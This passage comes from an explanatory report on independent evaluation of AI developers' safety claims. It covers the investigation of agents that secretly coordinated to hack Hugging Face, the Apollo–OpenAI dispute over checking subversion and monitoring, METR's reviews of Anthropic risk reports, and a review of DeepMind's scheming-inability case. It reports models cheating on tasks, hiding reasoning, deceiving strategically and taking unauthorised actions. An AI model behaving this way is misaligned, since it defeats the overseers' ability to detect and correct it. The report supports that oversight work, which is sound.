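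Funding can also make evaluators dependent on AI companies. METR relies mainly on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, but it accepts large amounts of free access to their models and needs the companies to grant it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access involves a trade-off, even if nobody says so.

### How OpenAI and its investigators edited the Hugging Face report

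In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test in which thousands of AI agents were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined in hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood published their findings that August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

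OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later compromise of the company's own infrastructure, and the company's handling of the affair. In a September letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) complained, citing The New York Times, that the company had dictated the terms and allowed data from only a single week. The agreed period was 18 days, but the complaint is fair about the evidence, because virtually all the transcripts that the investigators read came from the last seven days.

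The investigators had expected to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, because they kept reporting gaps in the data and OpenAI kept inviting them back. On the last visit they received a much more complete set of transcripts and discovered that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in the agents' joint project, was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, the published report might well have contained that mistake.

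OpenAI could redact anything not already public. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from the company. A statement at the top says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues admit that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report, but they stand by their conclusions.

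The admission makes the report more credible, but it also shows how little a redaction notice covers. The investigators can say if OpenAI cuts a paragraph, but no notice would show that they changed "alarming" to "notable" after a comment from OpenAI. Journalists and officials rely on such words to judge how serious a finding is. Evaluators could publish a short list of the changes they made at the developer's request, apart from factual corrections. They could leave out confidential details and still show whether the edits made the findings sound more or less serious.

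The investigators also did not see OpenAI's own report on the incident before it came out, and checking it was not part of their task. So OpenAI can't cite the investigators' report as confirmation of its own, even though the two may agree on many points.

### From the September promises to the November agreements

The Hugging Face incident put developers under pressure to give outsiders access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed on 12 September by promising independent evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

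Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in an open letter that month. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. The signatories ask for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation.

At the end of September, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement with four safety measures, including independent evaluation. The signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". The accord doesn't specify how evaluations should work, who may carry them out or what evaluators may publish, so a company could comply with it on almost any terms.

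Anthropic and OpenAI offered evaluators less in private negotiations than they had promised in public. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October Anthropic's position seemed to have softened, at least with some evaluators. Reuters also saw a contract of the kind already in use. It bars evaluators from publishing confidential information in their reports without the company's consent.

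Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it would keep the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators until they had learned how its models work. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said that it usually redacted confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. These replies don't flatly contradict the Reuters account. Anthropic did reserve approval over some reports, and a company that can redact anything confidential has considerable control over a text even if it never approves the whole.

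Within days Anthropic announced much better terms for METR. Six METR staff got company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic employees may talk to them much as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes Anthropic's three tiers of evaluator. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and don't need approval. METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier.

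It makes sense to give a trusted evaluator more access than a new one, but giving the new one weaker publication rights is harder to defend. Readers cannot judge a new evaluator by its track record, so they have more need to know that the developer did not control its report. Anthropic has said it would consider expanding the rights of SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier, after its current review.

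OpenAI's four agreements followed on 16 November. The company presented them as supporting its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The table lists them alongside the earlier arrangements.

| Agreement | What the evaluator can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review for Anthropic, early 2026 | One section of a risk report, with supporting non-public evidence | Anthropic could redact or veto the review; METR could disclose redactions and say that a review was under way |
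| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models and non-public information from four companies | Companies approved the release of their own information but not the text, and could withdraw silently |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | No veto; redactions only in set categories, which METR can publicly criticise |
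| SecureBio at Anthropic, October 2026 | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo at OpenAI, November 2026 | Four claims about subversion, for agreed models and periods, over four months | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, and Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions |
| METR at OpenAI, November 2026 | One reinforcement learning run; a second study, of monitoring, awaits agreement on scope | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
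| Transluce at OpenAI, November 2026 | OpenAI's alignment tests, with selected models and documents, over six weeks | Findings, except results about models that only staff use |
| Goodfire at OpenAI, November 2026 | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings; its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Goodfire's work is closer to consultancy than to independent review. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers fix problems, so it can't easily serve as an outside check on what the company tells the public. Transluce, a research lab, has a more independent task but can't publish results about internal models, which are the focus of much of the current concern. The two organisations plan a longer study with broader access in early 2027.

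OpenAI defends the arrangements as a first step in a field that has no standards yet, and thezvi also thinks they are worth having as a first step. They probably satisfy the accord, which requires very little, but they don't satisfy Altman's promise, because an employee studying the same risks could read Slack and speak to colleagues without first checking a list. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI fired, had been its technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. Boise State Public Radio quotes him calling the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

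### The dispute between Apollo and OpenAI

Apollo agreed to send six people to OpenAI for four months. They would find out whether its models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, which the agreement calls subversion, and whether OpenAI would notice. The agreement has four claims for Apollo to assess:

- OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
- Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
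- Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the rest. Each will list the questions that Apollo could not assess.

One unusual term, the attestation rule, covers what OpenAI employees tell Apollo. If an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule has some merit, since an engineer may be mistaken and a published error would damage both organisations. But it leaves confirmation to the company whose conduct is in question. To confirm the engineer's account independently, Apollo would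 have to find the gap in the monitoring logs, and OpenAI decides which logs Apollo gets. The rule is therefore tolerable mainly because Apollo can report a refusal.

In early December 2026 Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI was not giving its evaluators the access it had promised. He said the company had interpreted the assessment's scope as only one part of one model's training. Infobae identifies that part as the reinforcement learning stage, citing the AI Safety Database's reading of the public exchange that followed. Outside experts told TechCrunch that the restriction would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems act as intended.

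Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. According to Chen, evaluators had OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and Apollo could request more. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking.

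The disagreement may be partly about scope. Chen was defending the *initial* access, while Meinke was complaining about how OpenAI read the whole assessment. Both could be right if OpenAI meant to start with one run and add the rest later, but not if it regards that run as sufficient for all four claims. A reinforcement learning run could provide good evidence about the incentives in that run, but it would not cover incentives from other stages of training or establish that models had behaved well in months of use by staff.

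Nightingale concluded in a memo that Apollo had less access than OpenAI had announced, and too little to check the claims assigned to it. Nightingale expects Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Nightingale's founder had already criticized the arrangement, but the group's argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The claim about internal use is that something never happened, and Apollo can't support it without records covering all the relevant use.

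Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, and OpenAI has not said which part of Meinke's statement was wrong. Without these details, outsiders can't tell whether the company blocked something essential or whether the two were still negotiating over it. They also don't know whether METR, Goodfire and Transluce have had similar trouble, because none of the three commented to TechCrunch. Transluce had said at the start that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

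A more precise contract would have made the dispute much easier to judge. For each of the four claims, it could have listed the models, training stages, dates and records that Apollo would receive, and set a deadline for OpenAI to answer further requests. Meinke could then have pointed to a missing item, and Chen could have shown that OpenAI had delivered it or that the contract didn't require it. Talks over access were still going on in early December, and Apollo's final report had no publication date.

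## Reviewing a written safety case

A reviewer of a written safety case judges whether the evidence the developer has gathered supports the conclusion. This usually takes less access than Apollo needs, because Apollo has to gather its own evidence from OpenAI's records. A team can do some of the review with only the published document. METR has done this kind of review for several of Anthropic's reports, including the one from August 2026, and other reviewers could copy most of its method.

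### Rating each claim

A reviewer first has to find the claims the argument depends on. Developers don't always mark them, so METR chooses them itself, sometimes paraphrasing a claim or combining several sentences into one. For Larch, a reviewer would list the top-level claim about novices and the subclaims about the filter and the suspended accounts. The list should also include the rule connecting them, that a novice needs many correct answers in a row, even if the developer never wrote it down.

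METR then rates each claim in three ways:

- *Adequacy of information:* did the developer explain the evidence clearly, or leave gaps that it could easily have filled?
- *Analytical rigour:* does the reasoning support the claim, and is the developer as confident as the evidence allows?
- *Agreement:* does METR believe the claim, given the evidence in the report and from anywhere else?

METR can agree with a claim that does badly on rigour. Larch's developer tested the filter on the June build and then made a claim about the July build, which is poor reasoning. But a reviewer who had tested the July build separately might know that the claim was true.

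METR also grades each objection it raises. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim, though METR doesn't think it changes the key conclusion. A critical issue makes METR disagree with that conclusion. METR found no critical issues in its final reviews of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 or the automated research section of its February 2026 risk report.

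### The argument about automated research

In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. It reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, and that AI research was a good early proxy for other fields because Anthropic understood it best. The table shows how METR rated Anthropic's main claims in its updated review, which took Anthropic's planned corrections into account.

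| Claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, the point of fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
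| The risk would also be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |
| If Anthropic becomes less sure of the model's limits, its risk reports must cover more | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |

METR accepted that Opus 4.6 could not automate research and that the risk was very low, but was unsure that the first implied the second. One gap in the reasoning was that Anthropic had not explained why AI research would be automated before, for example, dangerous biology. METR thought AI research probably would be automated first, but lacked the expertise to check.

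The other gap was that a model can be dangerous without doing the whole job. AI progress could still accelerate enormously if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the overall direction. Anthropic could therefore prove that Opus 4.6 fell short of full automation without showing that the risk was low.

### Sixteen answers

Anthropic's evidence about what Opus 4.6 could do came mainly from a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic also ran autonomy tests, but the model did so well on most of them that those tests could no longer rule out dangerous ability. The key survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model carry out long tasks).

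The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 45%. METR graded this a significant issue because even a unanimous result would not have shown whether employees thought the chance was remote or close to 50%.

Participants initially disagreed. Three said such a replacement was likely within three months, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote in the risk report, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

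METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering something different". That may well be right, but the person still hadn't answered the question. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50%, four of them only after a follow-up, and that one answer was missing.

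METR missed this in its March review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, which used the same survey, and wrote that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. It discovered the missing answer during the later review, when Anthropic gave it the survey questions and details of the follow-up. A reviewer who sees a count such as "0 of 16" should therefore ask for the individual answers, with names removed if necessary.

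Anthropic also followed up only with the five people whose answers implied more risk, although some of the other eleven could have misunderstood the question too. METR thought that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to believe that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It rated the issue as minor. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by questioning everyone.

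The survey's wording may also have influenced people. Its introduction told employees that Anthropic would use the answers to decide whether the model had reached the ASL-4 threshold. The table containing the crucial question had a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR recommended neutral wording and either a "<1%" option or a box for entering any percentage.

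METR also wanted more respondents. If the 16 had been a random sample and all had genuinely said no, up to about one in six employees could still have held the opposite view, using the usual 95% confidence limit. But a larger survey would mainly give a better estimate of what employees believe, and METR's controlled trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity made it doubt that people can accurately judge such effects on their own work. It therefore suggested that Anthropic also track measures such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI research, which might reveal acceleration earlier.

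### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this, and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the original report alone. It agreed because it had other evidence. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and other data, which helped but were not conclusive.

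Much of this evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model, and a developer can't justify a release with the months of safe use that follow it. METR's agreement is good evidence that Opus 4.6 turned out to pose little risk of this kind, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had good enough grounds for saying so in February. It also provides little reassurance about the next model. METR noted that neither the report's claims nor its own review covered Claude Mythos Preview, which was more capable.

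The absence of public reports is also weaker evidence about some settings than others. For example, an AI company might have kept it secret if a model had begun to automate much of its research.

METR's grades can also mislead readers who look only at the table. "Significant" described how much an issue mattered after METR had considered its own tests and the public's experience. Without that outside evidence, METR would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and it would have graded some issues as critical if the answers had not satisfied it. METR explains this in its text, but a company could easily quote "agree" from the table without the explanation. Reviewers could make the difference clearer by giving two ratings for the main conclusion, one based only on the developer's report and one based on everything they know.

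### Two versions of a review

Only two issues from METR's original review of the automated research section are missing from its updated one. The significant one was the miscounted survey answer. Anthropic had also omitted the word "modest" when describing the improvements to scaffolding, a minor issue that made the survey result seem slightly stronger than it was.

METR advises readers to use the original review. It wrote the updated review before Anthropic had published its corrections, assuming they would appear, and promised another update if the published changes differed from what it expected in ways that affected its opinions. A reviewer with more time should wait for the corrected text, because it might otherwise approve a correction that the company never makes.

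The paired reviews of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, which METR (2026) published in March, record more changes. METR first reviewed the text it received on 11 February, then a revised text from 3 March. In the second review, it dropped two significant issues and six minor ones that it had raised in the first. One of these concerned Anthropic's argument in February that dangerous misalignment would mainly arise through reinforcement learning. METR had objected that other stages of training could also produce it.

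In the 2025 pilot, METR published only one review. An earlier draft of Anthropic's report had 17 minor issues and six significant ones, and the final version had nine minor and three significant, according to a footnote in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Some of the remaining issues were new, so readers can't work out how many of the original ones Anthropic fixed or what they were. Publishing both versions solves this problem and takes little extra work.

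### Questions about evidence outside the report

Reviewers cannot find some errors by reading a report, however carefully. In the pilot, METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its assessment would depend on and asked the company to confirm or reject each one. Some of the assumptions concerned the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic used as evidence that the model was not hiding bad intentions. That evidence would be weaker if training had discouraged the model from writing incriminating things.

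Anthropic first answered that the amount of such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The pilot report's writers had apparently not known this about their own company's training, so a reviewer who checked only their logic would have had no reason to object.

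METR tried to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. This is a good design because those employees can't simply repeat the official answers. But by the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person, after Anthropic asked for volunteers. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview could have exposed a false answer, but it provides little assurance that all the answers were true.

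During its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR asked Anthropic to clarify or expand on more than two dozen points. Anthropic had used an automated scan to check whether its training tasks rewarded models for seeking power, and it disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of them. It also explained that staff had looked at the unscanned tasks and found nothing to suggest they were worse than the rest. METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor.

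METR dropped some objections entirely and marked them as "resolved by private correspondence". The label shows where METR had objected, but readers can't see the evidence that changed its mind, so they have to trust its judgement. The developer also hasn't had to put that evidence in its own report. Where confidentiality allows, the developer should add it so that the next reviewer doesn't have to ask for it again.

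An answer can also reduce one worry while increasing another. Anthropic told METR that one of its experiments on covert behaviour had methodological problems and had probably overstated Opus 4.6's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

### Internal and external reviewers

The 2025 pilot offers the best comparison of internal and external reviewers, because Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR assessed the same report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal review. Both teams accepted the report's conclusion. Anthropic (2025) also asked them whether its redactions were appropriate.

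In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, one of the pilot report's writers said that the internal team disagreed with some of the framing, while METR disagreed with some details.

METR's main objection was to the claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought that Anthropic had not defined "complex" precisely enough, and that the model might do simple misaligned reasoning without writing any of it down. Anthropic's conclusions about the model's intentions relied partly on being able to see such reasoning. METR therefore only "mostly" agreed with the claim and became slightly less confident in the overall conclusion, though it still considered hidden misalignment unlikely because Opus 4's abilities were so limited. Bowman and colleagues believed they could have settled some of their disagreements with the reviewers with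 more time.

The two teams' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if METR had not seen the internal review. Anthropic gave METR a draft of that review soon after METR started work. METR also received a draft of the internal review of the Opus 4.6 report. Sharing the internal review saves time and can alert an outsider to problems that only insiders would notice, but METR may have adopted some of the internal team's assumptions. METR could have recorded its own ratings before opening the internal review, and then published any that it later changed.

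By March 2026 METR had more doubts about Anthropic's argument. It agreed that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but was uncertain about one of the report's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's alignment tests. METR expected that the model could recognise many of these tests as artificial. It also knew of misbehaviour that the tests had not caught. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. METR did not use identical methods to detect cheating in the two models, so the comparison is rough.

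METR also noticed that the Opus 4.6 report omitted an assumption stated in the 2025 report, that no other major AI developer was using Claude models at scale. Anthropic's 2025 conclusion had depended partly on this assumption because another company might have weaker safeguards. The Opus 4.6 report's argument about sabotage at other developers still relied on it. A reviewer can catch such omissions by comparing each report with the previous one, which is much easier if the same organisation reviews both.

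### Google DeepMind's safety case

Reviewers can find serious problems even if the developer barely takes part. In April 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The reviewers came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total.

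They examined an argument Google DeepMind published in 2025 that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that to cause such harm, a model would need both stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is an understanding of what it is and of its circumstances. DeepMind then used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

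The argument holds only if severe harm requires both abilities and the tests show that one is missing. The reviewers challenged both premises.

#### How the team worked

The team began by studying safety-case methods. Each member then read DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down any doubts before the group discussed them, so that the first person to speak would not influence the others. These notes already contained much of what the team later established. The members with the most experience in AI and safety engineering found the most problems in this initial reading, which suggests that even a short review can be worthwhile if the reviewers have relevant experience.

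The team next worked out what the safety case covered, and modelled the system and the ways it could cause harm. Two members checked the logic, each taking one branch of the argument and then criticising the other's work. Others examined the evidence and the literature DeepMind had cited. Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify deployment. In these, the team challenged DeepMind's reliance on its tests and on human oversight, and its failure to provide evidence about the organisation running the model, not just the model itself.

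The team judged the test results by asking how much more likely they would be if Gemini lacked an ability than if it had it. Suppose a model without the ability would fail a stealth test 95% of the time, and a model with it would fail only 5% of the time. After seeing a failure, someone who started out undecided should be 95% confident that the model lacks the ability. But if a capable model would also fail half the time, perhaps because it had too few tools in the test or deliberately underperformed, the same failure should raise that confidence to only about 66%.

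These numbers are invented. The reviewers published none of their own because they considered such estimates highly subjective and because the tests overlapped. Instead, they wrote that DeepMind's results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did badly on the tests, and weak support to the claim that it lacked these abilities in real use. The two members who tried the method said it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but they did not find its outputs directly useful.

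#### What was missing

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but DeepMind's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The case also did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

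The wording of the main claim also varied within the paper. In the abstract, DeepMind described the model as "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm through scheming. In the diagram of the argument, it wrote that the model "could not" cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, omitting both "almost certainly" and scheming. Someone who read only the diagram might think DeepMind had also ruled out severe harm from accidents and human misuse.

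DeepMind had limited the case to "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether this meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services such as Search and Android. DeepMind expected the case to hold for immediate successors of the model within four months, but did not specify any measurable change that would invalidate it. Google would meanwhile be trying to improve its models' planning and understanding of context, which could give a successor the abilities that Gemini was supposed to lack.

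The reviewers' most interesting objection was that severe harm doesn't require exceptional stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so an AI system under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause it. The reviewers replied with two accidents in which nobody needed stealth to do major damage. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

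CrowdStrike is a good counterexample to the premise as DeepMind wrote it. Knight Capital is a weaker one, because its losses were less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both incidents were mistakes, so DeepMind could narrow its premise to deliberate harm. It would then have to explain why checks that fail to stop mistakes would stop deliberate harm, and the reviewers found no worked examples or formal threat analysis in the paper that would help.

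#### Recommendations and limits

Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers state what decision a safety case is meant to support, define the harm it covers, describe the system and its surroundings, and justify how long the case will remain valid. Developers should also share the hazard analysis behind the case. If some evidence must stay confidential, they should disclose that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, let trusted reviewers see it.

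Reviewers should analyse the risks themselves before reading the developer's analysis, and then compare the two. This takes longer, but it helps them notice dangers the developer never considered. They should also look for signs that people inside the company use the safety case to understand the risks, rather than treating it as paperwork.

DeepMind clarified its intended top-level claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers had little other contact with the company. Some of the missing material may therefore exist inside Google, and the reviewers spent part of their time building substitutes for it. With closer contact, they could have returned the case early, asked for the missing analysis and resumed once they had it. METR had that kind of exchange with Anthropic, which is partly why it could judge both the written argument and the actual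 risk.

The reviewers also set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, a technique for countering the developer's bias towards its own case. They held DeepMind to the standard for a real deployment decision, which is harsh if the paper was only research. They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and considered its gaps typical of the field. They concluded that the published case failed to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was safe, not that the model was dangerous.

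## Listing the claims and comparing them

Reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found its main claim worded two different ways in the same paper. A developer that has published a system card and two risk reports about a model, and given several interviews, may have produced dozens of such variations, and few people read all the documents. A claim register makes the variations easier to find. It is a table with one row for each safety claim, taken from every document about the model, including those by outside evaluators.

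### Building the register

Someone has to read the documents and copy out every sentence that states how risky the model is or that a safeguard works. They should copy the exact words, because a paraphrase can lose an important hedge or condition. A sentence that makes two claims needs two rows. For example, "Larch is safe to release because our filter blocks dangerous requests" makes one claim about the model and another about the filter.

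The table lists the nine fields, with invented examples of what goes wrong when one is missing.

| Field | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact wording | One document has "nearly all" and another has "all". Someone enters both as "the filter works", which hides a contradiction. |
| Model version | The engineers measure 97% on the June build and an evaluator measures 80% on the July build. The results seem to conflict, but both may be right. |
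| Safeguards on or off | An evaluator gets dangerous help from Larch with the filter off, and the developer gets none with it on. This also looks like a conflict and isn't one. |
| Threat considered | The developer calls the risk from novices low, and an evaluator calls the risk from trained biologists high. Readers think they disagree about the same people. |
| Threshold | Two reports place Larch "below the threshold", but the developer raised the threshold between them. The matching words hide a change. |
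| Date of evidence | A December statement repeats the June result, and readers take it for new confirmation. |
| Confidence | One team is almost certain and another has serious doubts, but both appear as "agrees". |
| Owner | The engineers discover that their test was faulty, and nobody corrects the system card. |
| Source | A system card and an interview both give 97%. They look like two findings, but both come from the same log. |

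The source field should point to the underlying data where possible. Anthropic's "none of the participants" seemed to cover every survey answer until METR learned that one was missing.

Whoever keeps the register should sort the rows by threat and look for pairs of claims that seem to conflict or that agree suspiciously well. If two claims seem to conflict but differ only in scope, the developer should state the difference wherever it repeats either one. If the conflict is real, at least one claim needs correcting. The person keeping the register should leave unknown fields blank and ask the claim's owner to fill them in. If the owner doesn't know which model a claim describes, the developer should not publish it.

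Filling in the fields requires care even when a developer reports its evidence openly. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic summarised biology results for Claude Opus 4.6 in a single column, but two entries come from a trial and an expert exercise on the older Claude Opus 4, and another comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic labelled all three, but someone copying the numbers in a hurry could easily enter them under the wrong model.

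Dates can be just as awkward to record. The August report covers events up to 15 July, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) attributes the report's higher misalignment rating mainly to tests that the UK AI Security Institute ran between 25 and 28 July. Recording 15 July as the date of all the evidence would therefore misdate the main evidence for that change.

### Results with and without safeguards

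Developers test a model without safeguards to find out what it can do, and with safeguards to find out what users can get from it. The two results need separate rows because they support different claims.

The trial on Claude Opus 4 is an example of a test without safeguards. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use Claude. Deloitte consultants graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25% and the Claude group 63%, about 2.5 times as high. The threshold for stronger protections was 2.8 times. Every participant still made critical mistakes. The trial is evidence about the model's knowledge, but not about whether Anthropic's filters work.

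Anthropic now sells one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but Fable 5 has more filters. In Anthropic's tests of skills such as writing software exploits, Mythos 5 did far better than the older Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8, because its filters detect cybersecurity requests and send them to the older model. A journalist could therefore correctly report either that Anthropic's new model is much better at hacking than the old one or that it is about the same, depending on which form the report describes.

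A developer that recorded only the result with safeguards could miss a growing danger. Suppose the next version of Larch can provide far more information about pathogens, but the engineers have also improved the filter. The risk to the public might still be "low", and a single row would show no change. But the company would now depend much more on the filter, and a failure that would have done little harm last year could be serious this year. The result without safeguards is also the relevant one if someone steals the model, gets past the filter or uses the model through a route that has no filter.

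Results from tests without safeguards can also alarm people more than they should. In the UK institute's July tests, AI agents took unauthorised action against real targets on the internet in ten of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, including an attempt to hide malicious code in an open-source project. The testers had removed the model's normal safeguards and deliberately given it internet access. These results are good evidence of what the model will try under those conditions, but they don't show how often a customer's copy would do the same.

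### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company disclosed in the system card that Apollo Research had tested an early version and advised against deploying it internally or publicly. Because the advice was about that early version, the release does not by itself show that Anthropic overruled Apollo. The register below lists Apollo's advice beside Anthropic's decision, both in shortened form.

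| Field | Apollo's advice | Anthropic's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The model deceives strategically so often that Anthropic should not deploy it | The model's worrying behaviour is not a major new risk, and Anthropic can release it |
| Model version | An early version | The final version |
| Safeguards | Not specified | On, though mainly against weapons misuse and theft of the model |
| Threat | Scheming and strategic deception | Misaligned behaviour, including deception |
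| Threshold | None; Apollo compared the model with others it had studied | None for deception; Anthropic compared the model with others already in wide use |
| Date of evidence | Before release, during development | Before release, including tests of later versions |
| Confidence | High, for the early version | Moderate; Anthropic still expected worrying results in Apollo's tests |
| Owner | Apollo | Anthropic; no named person |
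| Source | Passages quoted in Anthropic's system card | The same system card |

The two claims are about different versions of the model, so they don't contradict each other. Anthropic explained that the early version had been far too willing to follow harmful instructions in its system prompt, the text a developer gives a model before a conversation. Most of Apollo's tests used system prompts that told the model to pursue a goal at all costs. Anthropic believed that the model's excessive willingness to follow harmful instructions accounted for most of what Apollo saw, and had since reduced it.

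That explanation is plausible, but Apollo had not tested the final version when Anthropic published the system card. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had repeated Apollo's tests on the final version and relied on similar tests of its own. It also expected the final version to do only somewhat better in Apollo's scenarios, which it considered unrepresentative of ordinary use. The register should therefore leave Apollo's opinion of the final version blank. It would be unfair for a critic to say that Apollo opposed its release, or for Anthropic to have said that Apollo was satisfied with it. Rerunning Apollo's tests would have been the obvious way to fill the gap.

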